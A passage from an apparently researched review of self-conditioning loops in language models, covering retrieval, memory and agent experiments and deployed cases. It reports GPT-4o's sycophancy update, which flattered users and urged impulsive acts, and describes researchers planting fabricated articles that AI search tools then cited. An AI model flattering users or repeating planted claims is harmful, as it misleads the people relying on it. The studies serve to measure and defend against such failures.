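On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page, the retrieved paragraphs contained the correct answer for 49.5% of questions in the first round, 66.1% in the second and 67.1% in the seventh. On three other question sets, the share rose by 14 to 16 points in the second round and changed little afterwards. Accuracy on HotPotQA rose from 65.5% in the first round to 71.2% in the second and 72.9% in the seventh.

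Feng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Generation Synergy Augmented Large Language Models*, found smaller gains over five rounds with a similar method. The share of the model's background documents that contained the correct answer rose from 44.0% to 48.8% on Natural Questions by the fourth round, then fell to 48.0%. On HotPotQA, it rose from 34.2% to 35.6% and ended at 33.6%.

These loops level off because the pages stay the same. Once the first answer supplies the missing name, later answers add little to the query. A false answer can lead the search to irrelevant pages but can't create a page that supports it. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, every wrong answer became a document that the next search could find.

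Shao and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, and neither they nor Feng and colleagues measured how much repeated answers to the same question varied. So their results can't show whether searching a fixed collection prevents the loss of variety that Druck and Smith found. A better comparison would run the same model on the same questions twice, adding each answer only to the query in one run and to the index in the other.

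Even with a fixed collection, an early mistake can persist. Shao and colleagues examined 20 HotPotQA questions that their method had apparently got wrong after two rounds. Five of the answers were actually right. In 10 of the other 15, completely wrong reasoning in the first round had misled the second search.

Feng and colleagues tried to limit this problem by hiding the previous answer from the model when it wrote the next one, while still using that answer in the search. With five worked examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 38.0% on Natural Questions and from 30.6% to 33.4% on HotPotQA. On TriviaQA, where accuracy was already higher, it fell from 80.6% to 79.4%.

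## Experiments with a model's own context, memory and index

A chatbot usually takes the whole conversation as input for each reply, including its own earlier replies. This is the shortest self-conditioning loop, since each round lasts one reply and the parameters never change. Feng and colleagues instead hid the model's previous answer so that one mistake wouldn't lead to the next.

### Mistakes planted in the history

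A model may make more mistakes late in a conversation because the text is long or because it already contains mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two causes with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

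All but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The success rate per turn started at 100% and kept falling, although a constant rate of 95% would have produced the same overall result.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every planted total was correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, which is the self-conditioning effect, and larger models were no less susceptible to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the same ability that lets a model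 learn from examples in its prompt. Training teaches the model to continue a text plausibly, so a list of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

The damage in a real conversation depends on how strongly errors lead to more errors. As a simple illustration, let a be the chance of an error after a perfect history, f the share of earlier turns that were wrong, and k the strength of the effect:

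$$e = a + k f, \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad e^* = \frac{a}{1-k} \quad\text{if } k < 1$$

With a = 2% and k = 0.5, the error rate eventually doubles to 4%. With k = 0.9, it rises slowly toward 20% and would be about 9% after 100 turns. Planting errors lets researchers set f directly instead of waiting for it to grow.

It also means that the model had not made the mistakes that appeared on its side of the conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the same wrong totals would have done as much harm in the user's messages.

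Reasoning before answering made a large difference. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Sinha and colleagues write in the abstract of their first version that recent thinking models "do not self-condition". They claim only that thinking mitigates the effect in the later version's abstract, although a heading in the body still reads "Thinking fixes self-conditioning". The weaker claim is easier to defend because the test covers only one family of thinking models and one kind of arithmetic.

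It's unclear which part of thinking helps. The Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The system also deletes their reasoning after each turn, and the researchers found that this reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still self-conditioned, but their old reasoning had to stay in the history because they stopped reasoning without it.

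Asking models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first but used up their context sooner, and it made little difference to the Qwen3 thinking models. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked much better, though this remedy suits the task unusually well because the model needs only the last total.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in agents, language models that work through a task in many steps, often using tools. They read annotated records of failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They didn't read successful runs, so the figures don't show how often those contain the same repetition.

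### Wrong drafts

Keeping a running total is an easy task, and thinking may protect a model less when the earlier text is a detailed attempt at a hard problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. They tested the three proprietary models only on mathematics because of cost.

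For each set, the researchers collected wrong solutions from the three open-weight models that did best on it. They kept only questions that these models answered correctly some of the time. Each tested model then attempted the questions either from scratch or after reading one or two of the wrong solutions, which it was told to check first.

Cheng and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy contextual drag and put it at 10–20%, though individual results vary far more widely. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and in Game of 24 the player combines four numbers to make 24.

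| Model | Problems | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2025 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

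The HMMT set has only 21 questions, so GPT-5's six-point loss is weak evidence by itself. The Game of 24 set has 653, and the losses there are too large to be chance. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so the extra text doesn't explain the losses either.

In Game of 24, the models also copied some of the structure of wrong drafts. Each solution is a tree of arithmetic operations, so the researchers could count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. By this measure, the new solutions that models wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch.

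Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, accuracy still dropped substantially on most problem sets, except general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly rejected the draft. In these cases, Nvidia's Nemotron models mostly recovered, sometimes doing better than from scratch, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. Selecting attempts with a correct verdict should make the results look better than they are, so the measured drop for GPT-OSS-20B is probably an underestimate.

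This is hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking is a cure, since all of these models reason before answering. One likely explanation is that Sinha and colleagues' thinking models ignored their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told theirs to examine the drafts. Reasoning may protect a model from its old mistakes mainly by making it rely less on its earlier answers.

Most of the drafts in the main experiment came from other models, so it tested the effect of wrong solutions in general. In a smaller experiment, GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, then repeatedly read its own latest solution, right or wrong, and wrote a new one. Its average accuracy over 16 runs declined from round to round. When the same model instead made independent attempts and took a majority vote, accuracy improved with the number of attempts. The researchers chose this model because contextual drag affected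 it badly, and other models may not deteriorate in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, the model planned a fresh approach and kept only the steps of the draft that fitted the plan. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 20.5% to 45.8%, still below the 58.6% it scored with no draft, and at least doubled the computation required. In the second, they fine-tuned the same model to start over whenever it found an error. With one wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 problems of AIME, another competition, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. The fine-tuned model also made worse use of correct drafts, a drawback of any fix that teaches a model to discard its earlier work, because some of that work is good.

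### Removing the model's past replies

A simpler fix is to delete the model's earlier replies from its context. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote each reply from the full history and from several shortened versions. GPT-5 compared the results. One of the researchers checked 80 of its quality verdicts and agreed with 74.

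Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary or keeping only the last exchange gave quality comparable to the full history for three of the four models. "Comparable" here includes small but real losses. Both versions used about an eighth of the text. Removing every past reply while keeping the user's messages gave comparable quality for only one model, although the loss was modest. Removing the user's earlier messages as well made replies much worse.

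A short history is often enough because people change the subject. By the researchers' count, 36.4% of later messages could be answered without any history. But a model can't answer a message like "the second reference isn't working" without seeing the list of references it gave.

In the main comparison, the old replies came from the logged conversations, so the tested models were mostly reading another model's words. In a separate run that fed each model its own replies, leaving them out often did no harm. The researchers also trained a small classifier to decide, message by message, whether GPT-5.2 should see its past replies. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance using 87% of the text, a fairly small saving.

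Huang and colleagues also looked for direct damage, which they call context pollution. In one conversation, the user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and later asks for t-SNE, another method, instead. The model writes the t-SNE code but carries over a UMAP setting, which introduces a bug. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged context pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, the model stuck to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something different.

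To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies. All 96 errors of the three most common types disappeared. This shows that length alone doesn't produce these errors, but the test was bound to succeed to some extent, because a model can't carry over a UMAP setting from unrelated code. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the researchers had regenerated the replies with the original history, and they don't report that comparison.

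The better evidence comes from experiments in which a simulated user reveals a school-level word problem one fact at a time. Models tend to answer before they have all the facts and invent the missing ones, and an invented detail can end up in the final answer. Removing the model's earlier replies from the context recovered part of the lost accuracy.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) proposes editing the history more selectively. A second model infers what the user wants from their messages, checks the earlier replies against it, and can restart the conversation with only the work it judges correct. This keeps useful replies, but the repair is only as good as the second model's judgement.

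### What a model-generated index can lose

Long histories and large document collections don't fit in a model's context, so the system must select which parts to include. If the index consists of model-written summaries and a summary omits a detail, a search for that detail can miss the passage it came from. Using a better model to read the search results can't fix this, because that model never receives the passage. The system has to search the full text as well, or write a new summary from the original.

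To see how one wrong summary can spread, suppose a town council's minutes for 1931 read, "The road bridge, opened in 1928, has reopened after repairs."

In the first round, a model summarises the minutes as "Road bridge opens, 1931" and files them under the 1930s. In the second round, someone asks when the bridge opened. The search finds the summary, the model answers 1931 without opening the minutes, and the system saves the answer as a memory entry.

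In the third round, the model tidies its index and merges two entries that give the same year into "Road bridge opened in 1931 (confirmed)". It also rewrites its overview of the 1920s without mentioning a bridge. When someone asks what the council built in that decade, the search returns the overview, so the answer omits the bridge, and the system saves that answer too.

The second entry came from the first, so it was no evidence that the first was right. The minutes were correct throughout, and someone can rebuild the index from them as long as they exist. If the system deleted them to save space, the correct year is lost. Unlike a public website, a private index also has few outside readers who might notice the mistake.

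Rewriting an entry can lose information even when it adds no errors. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. If the system writes the entry only once, the chance stays at 95%.

### Agents that reuse their own attempts

An agent's memory is often simpler than this index. The system saves each task with the agent's solution, and when a new task arrives, it shows the agent the most similar past tasks and solutions as worked examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the solutions vary in quality, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*.

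They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for adding new solutions to the memory: add none, add all, add those that a language model approves, and add those that pass a comparison with the correct answer. They call the last rule human evaluation, but a program made the comparison.

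| New solutions added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Checked against correct answers | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, even though saving everything gave them 12 to 24 times as many examples. Checking against correct answers gave the best result every time. This left the loop only half-open, but it more than doubled the accuracy of the health-records agent. The differences for network attacks are small enough to be due to chance with 1,200 tasks.

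The model's approval had less predictable effects. It nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but in driving the agent did worse with it than with no new examples.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to a tendency they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's solution resembled the stored solution. Close matches become more common as the memory grows, which helps if the stored solutions are right and hurts if they're wrong.

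They tested this in the driving task by giving the agent the same past examples but with the correct paths in place of its own. Performance improved immediately under every rule. When the agent saved everything, or everything a model had approved, the gap between the two versions widened as the memory grew. Since the choice of examples was the same, the errors stored in them must have caused the difference. With strict checking, the gap narrowed, and by the end the agent's own solutions worked slightly better as examples than the correct paths.

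The researchers also tried to correct the memory by deleting any example that had been retrieved several times and had usually led to a poor solution. When they judged the outcomes against correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged them, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The model's unreliable judgments had already let bad examples into the memory, and now they also led to some good ones being deleted.

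### Memories that the model rewrites

Other agents store lessons instead of whole solutions, and the model revises them as it goes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes what can go wrong when the model rewrites the entire memory after every task. In its example, an agent used an existing memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

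The researchers call this context collapse. It differs from the gradual loss in the calculation above because a single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. They report only this one case in detail, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries seem to contradict this, since they shortened the history drastically with little harm. But each summary came directly from an original reply and was never rewritten, and the user's messages remained in full. Dynamic Cheatsheet's model, by contrast, had only the last version of its cheatsheet to work from. An agent may also need exact details about its tools that a conversation can do without.

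Zhang and colleagues propose a system called ACE that stores memory as a list of numbered entries, each holding one lesson and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. The model examines its latest attempt and proposes a few new or revised entries. An ordinary program merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates. Because ACE never rewrites the whole memory, a bad update can spoil a few entries but can't erase the rest.

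ACE was tested on AppWorld and on two sets of financial questions, FiNER and Formula. In FiNER, the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 categories, and in Formula it does financial calculations. ACE wrote its lessons either in advance, from separate training tasks, or during the test, adding to them after each answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled every role in ACE.

| Memory | Correct answers shown while writing lessons | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
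|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE, in advance | Yes | 59.4% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE, in advance | No | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE, during the test | Yes | – | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, during the test | No | 59.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, during the test | Yes | – | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, during the test | No | 51.9% | 68.3% | 62.5% |

(The AppWorld column averages four scores, so its baseline is lower than the 63.7% in the collapse example.)

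On AppWorld, ACE did almost as well without the correct answers as with them. It still had an outside signal, because the agent's code either ran or failed. FiNER, which involves labelling items in company reports, gives no such feedback. When ACE added lessons during the FiNER test without correct answers, its accuracy fell below that of the model with no memory. Dynamic Cheatsheet also lost accuracy on both financial datasets under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading signals can fill the memory with bad lessons.

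Formula is an exception, where ACE's lessons raised accuracy by 11 points without access to correct answers, slightly more than with them. A model can evidently learn something useful from its own unchecked attempts, at least in calculations, where an inconsistent result may reveal a mistake.

ACE scored 59.5% on AppWorld with lessons from the training tasks and 56.1% without them. The lower score is the fairer comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet, and it is still four points higher than Dynamic Cheatsheet's. But ACE also examines its attempts more thoroughly, so its use of separate entries may not explain the whole difference.

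Keeping old entries, like accumulating training data, limits accidental losses but does not limit consistent mistakes. ACE could use its counts of helpful and harmful entries to remove the bad lessons these mistakes produce, but only if it gets feedback that the answers were wrong.

Neither ACE nor Xiong and colleagues' agents organise their memories as summary trees or graphs of linked facts, so these experiments don't test the loop in the bridge example. To test it directly, researchers could build such an index, have a model answer questions from it, add the answers to the index, and have the model rewrite the summaries and links. After several rounds, they could compare it with an index rebuilt from the original documents, and count the wrong answers and the correct passages that searches no longer find.

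## What has been observed in deployed systems

Researchers built the loops in these experiments on purpose so they could change one part and compare the results. In a commercial product, a loop can form unintentionally, and the evidence then comes from the company's own investigation or from what outsiders can infer from the product's answers.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the spread of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no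 starting rate, so the words may still have been very rare.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. Its instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

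The instructions explain part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was adding to it. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Some retellings change this to 76.2% of cases, which is a different claim, because a dataset can show a positive difference even if the reward preferred the plain answer on many of its tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference, which would determine how fast the word could spread.

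A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI applied the reward only within it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion, but the absolute increases could still be very different. For example, the rate with the instructions might have doubled from 80 to 160 mentions per 10,000 answers while the rate without them doubled from 1 to 2.

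OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other answers. This is plausible because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. But something else in the same training run could have made the habit more common in both, and OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

So far, the case involves a badly designed reward and no loop between models. OpenAI then proposes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the answers a model generates during training. Developers reuse some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples, and the next model becomes more inclined to mention goblins before any reward applies.

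The reuse would let the reward's effect build up, as it does when each RLHF run starts from the previous run's policy. If the reward triples the odds of a goblin each time, a rate of 0.1% would grow to 2.6% over three successive models. Without the reuse, the rate would end at 0.3% in each model.

OpenAI's evidence for the reuse is a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also led to other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found or how many an earlier model's data contained. It also doesn't report training a model without those examples, so the loop is an inference.

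GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. This fits the proposed loop, but GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been acting on it directly. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, copying a model's text rarely strengthened a trait, whereas a steady preference often did. By analogy, the reward probably caused most of the increase, and the reused answers at most carried its effect from one model to the next.

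OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be unclear whether removing the reward or filtering the data was responsible. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI simply added an instruction to avoid the subject.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious problem a year earlier, when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

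OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

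Adding a reward can reverse a model's preferences even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer one point less than a frank one, while a reward based on users' thumbs ratings gives it two points more. The flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall if thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, but 0.2 points higher if they count for 40%. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each reward, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

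User ratings can form a half-open loop, like other human labels in RLHF. Amplification would take at least two rounds, with users rating the more flattering answers and those ratings making the next model more flattering still. OpenAI withdrew this model within days, and neither of its accounts mentions training on ratings of the withdrawn model's answers. One badly weighted reward is enough to explain the episode, and the theory of sycophancy under RLHF also requires only one training run.

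A flattering model that stayed in use longer could have created a loop. OpenAI says it fine-tunes a pre-trained base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. Starting again from the base model should remove habits that earlier fine-tuning put into the parameters. But if a flattering model wrote some of the responses, the new model can learn the habit from them, as OpenAI believes happened with the goblins. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

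User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI compares models in a small trial using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The people who tried this model seemed to like it, but the trial measured short-term user approval, which the model had been partly trained to produce. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

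### One classifier as filter, labeller and judge

Training and testing overlapped in a similar way for years with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it.

In 29 of the papers, developers used Perspective to remove supposedly toxic text before training a language model. In 61, researchers used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also used its scores as labels to train other toxicity classifiers and methods that steer a model away from toxic text, then graded the results with Perspective.

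The Perspective classifier's errors were systematic. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. It also missed real abuse, giving one abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Using the same classifier twice hides such errors. Suppose a collection contains only harmless text, 10% of it in a dialect that the classifier misjudges. The classifier flags 30% of the dialect text and 5% of the rest, or 7.5% overall. After developers delete everything it flagged, the dialect makes up 7.6% of what remains. If a model reproduces those proportions, the classifier flags only 6.9% of its output. By this measure the model has become less toxic, although there was no toxic text to remove. A second classifier with different errors, or a human reader, might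 reveal the mistake.

Filtering text with Perspective becomes a self-conditioning loop if the model's output goes into the next collection and developers filter it again. Until then, the filtered text doesn't have to come from the model being trained. With the same error rates, a model that copies proportions exactly, and each collection replacing the last, five rounds would reduce the dialect from 10% to 2.4% of the text. The bias against the dialect would be the same in every round, as in the theory of selection by a fixed preference.

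Hartmann and colleagues describe what happens in practice as amplification, but they acknowledge that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. They didn't measure a bias growing through successive models. They also counted papers rather than models, so their counts don't show how many models developers both filtered and graded with Perspective.

The best numerical evidence concerns the grading. Jigsaw sometimes retrained its Perspective classifier without announcing it. An earlier study that Hartmann and colleagues cite used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark, so the ranking depended partly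 on the classifier version. These results don't measure how much of the classifier's bias the models had learned.

### How much cited text is machine-written

Retrieval leaves more public evidence than training does, because AI search tools usually list their sources. Druck and Smith ran GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on the pages that ChatGPT cited for the questions in their simulations. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, when they collected new citations for the same questions.

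*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) provides an independent check. The researchers put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 73% of these and ran another detector, Pangram, on it.

| Study | AI system | Questions | Cited pages classed as AI-written |
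|---|---|---|---|
| Druck and Smith, January 2026 | ChatGPT | Mostly lists and comparisons | 38.9% |
| Druck and Smith, June 2026 | ChatGPT | Mostly lists and comparisons | 42.7% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT | Politics, health, environment | 7.3% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Perplexity | Politics, health, environment | 9.4% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Gemini | Politics, health, environment | 14.7% |
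| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Copilot | Politics, health, environment | 27.8% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | All four | Politics, health, environment | 16% |

The two ChatGPT figures are very far apart, partly because Allaham and Diakopoulos calculated theirs as 765 of all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including pages they couldn't read. If they could read the usual 73%, the share among readable pages would be about 10%.

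The type of question probably explains much of the rest. In Druck and Smith's January data, the share was 41.1% for entity questions but 20.6% for editorial ones, which ask for advice. Companies have a commercial reason to publish many cheap pages about the best products or restaurants. For politics, health and the environment, the tools relied more on official sources, and government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites.

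The detectors also add uncertainty. Allaham and Diakopoulos report 100% accuracy on a curated set of 200 human and 200 AI-written texts. They then tried both detectors on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero 30%. They couldn't confirm that AI had written every article, so the real miss rates may be lower.

If a detector catches a share s of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the observed share q and the true share t are related by

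$$q = s\,t + f\,(1-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If GPTZero missed AI-written pages at the same rate as in the 105 articles and raised no false alarms, Druck and Smith's 42.7% would mean a true share of 61%. If it instead caught 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, the true share would be 41%. What counts as a false alarm depends partly on how "AI-written" is defined, because Druck and Smith also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed", which could include pages that someone wrote and then polished with a chatbot.

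The rise from January to June is more reliable than the figure for either month, provided the detector's error rates stayed the same. It is too large to be sampling error, since each figure has a margin of about one percentage point. But text from newer models might be easier or harder to detect, and ChatGPT's search tool may have changed between the two collections. Druck and Smith had no version of ChatGPT with the old search tool for comparison in June.

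These figures also don't show whether AI tools favour AI-written pages, because that depends on what else they could have cited. Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 web pages, which found substantial signs of AI writing on about a tenth of the pages sampled in July 2026 and on over a third of those that had appeared since ChatGPT's launch. The 16% in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit is higher than the share for all pages, which suggests that the tools favour AI-written text, but lower than the share for recent pages, which suggests the opposite. The studies also identified AI text in different ways, so even the right comparison would be imprecise.

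In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews using questions on subjects such as health and money, where bad advice can do real harm. The summaries cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that weren't among the retrieved results, so a ranking that favours machine text can't be the whole explanation. Google could be finding those pages through other searches that outsiders don't see.

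### Whose text it is

A detector that separates human from AI text can't show whether a model is reading its own output. An AI-written page that ChatGPT cites may come from Gemini, Claude or an older version of ChatGPT. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they couldn't tell which cited pages were self-authored. In their simulations, self-authored articles influenced the answers far more than other AI-written pages did, so the total share of AI text could be a poor measure of the loop's strength.

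The detectors can also miss a loop. If the person in the bridge example took only the date from the model and wrote the article themselves, a perfect detector would class the page as human-written. Druck and Smith make the same point about writers who use ChatGPT to compile a list but write the article on their own. Conversely, an AI-written summary of an archive's records may contain no information that originated with a model.

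Counting the pages that agree doesn't help much either. Kumari gives the example of a gadget review. One AI system summarises the review, a website turns the summary into a buying guide, and another site rewrites the guide. A later AI search finds several pages that agree, although only one person tested the gadget.

In most published cases of AI tools citing AI-written pages, one system cites text written by another. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by xAI's models, on subjects including the British historian Richard Evans and alleged links between the Iranian government and a telecommunications company. Such citations can spread mistakes between the two companies' models, but they would form a self-conditioning loop only if Grokipedia had also drawn on text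 from OpenAI's models.

In September 2025, in another case, Lily Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news about search engines. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* reports that Perplexity described a Google update that didn't exist, citing two AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The false claim passed from AI-generated text into Perplexity's answer without any developer retraining a model.

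A tool can make this mistake without preferring machine text. The same article describes a blog post that the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote in 20 minutes, naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing an invented championship. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his claims, though Claude wasn't.

### Planting text on the live web

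Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes a more systematic test by researchers at Fudan University. They drafted articles with ChatGPT, revised them by hand and added invented names and numbers that they could later recognise. One set of articles explained a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", another promoted a fictional keyboard, and a third argued about whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years.

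Before publishing their articles about the fictional subjects, the researchers checked that none of the ten AI search tools they were testing could already give an informative answer about those subjects or repeat the planted details. They then posted the articles on nine sites that the tools often cited, and asked the tools five questions about each subject every day for a week. This design is stronger than an audit of existing citations, because any later mention of the planted details almost certainly came from the articles.

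Eight of the ten tools cited the posts about the invented protocol. The table covers the four tools that the researchers classify as working mainly with the English-language web. It counts answers from the first day each tool cited a post.

| Tool | Answers linking to a post | Answers containing a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 6% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0% |
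| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 10% |

Leaving out the days before the first citation makes the tools look more susceptible. ChatGPT's seven citations are 35% of the 20 answers counted, but would be 20% of the 35 answers from a full week of five questions a day. The last column shows that a citation doesn't always carry an error into the answer. Perplexity linked to the posts 13 times without repeating any of the planted details.

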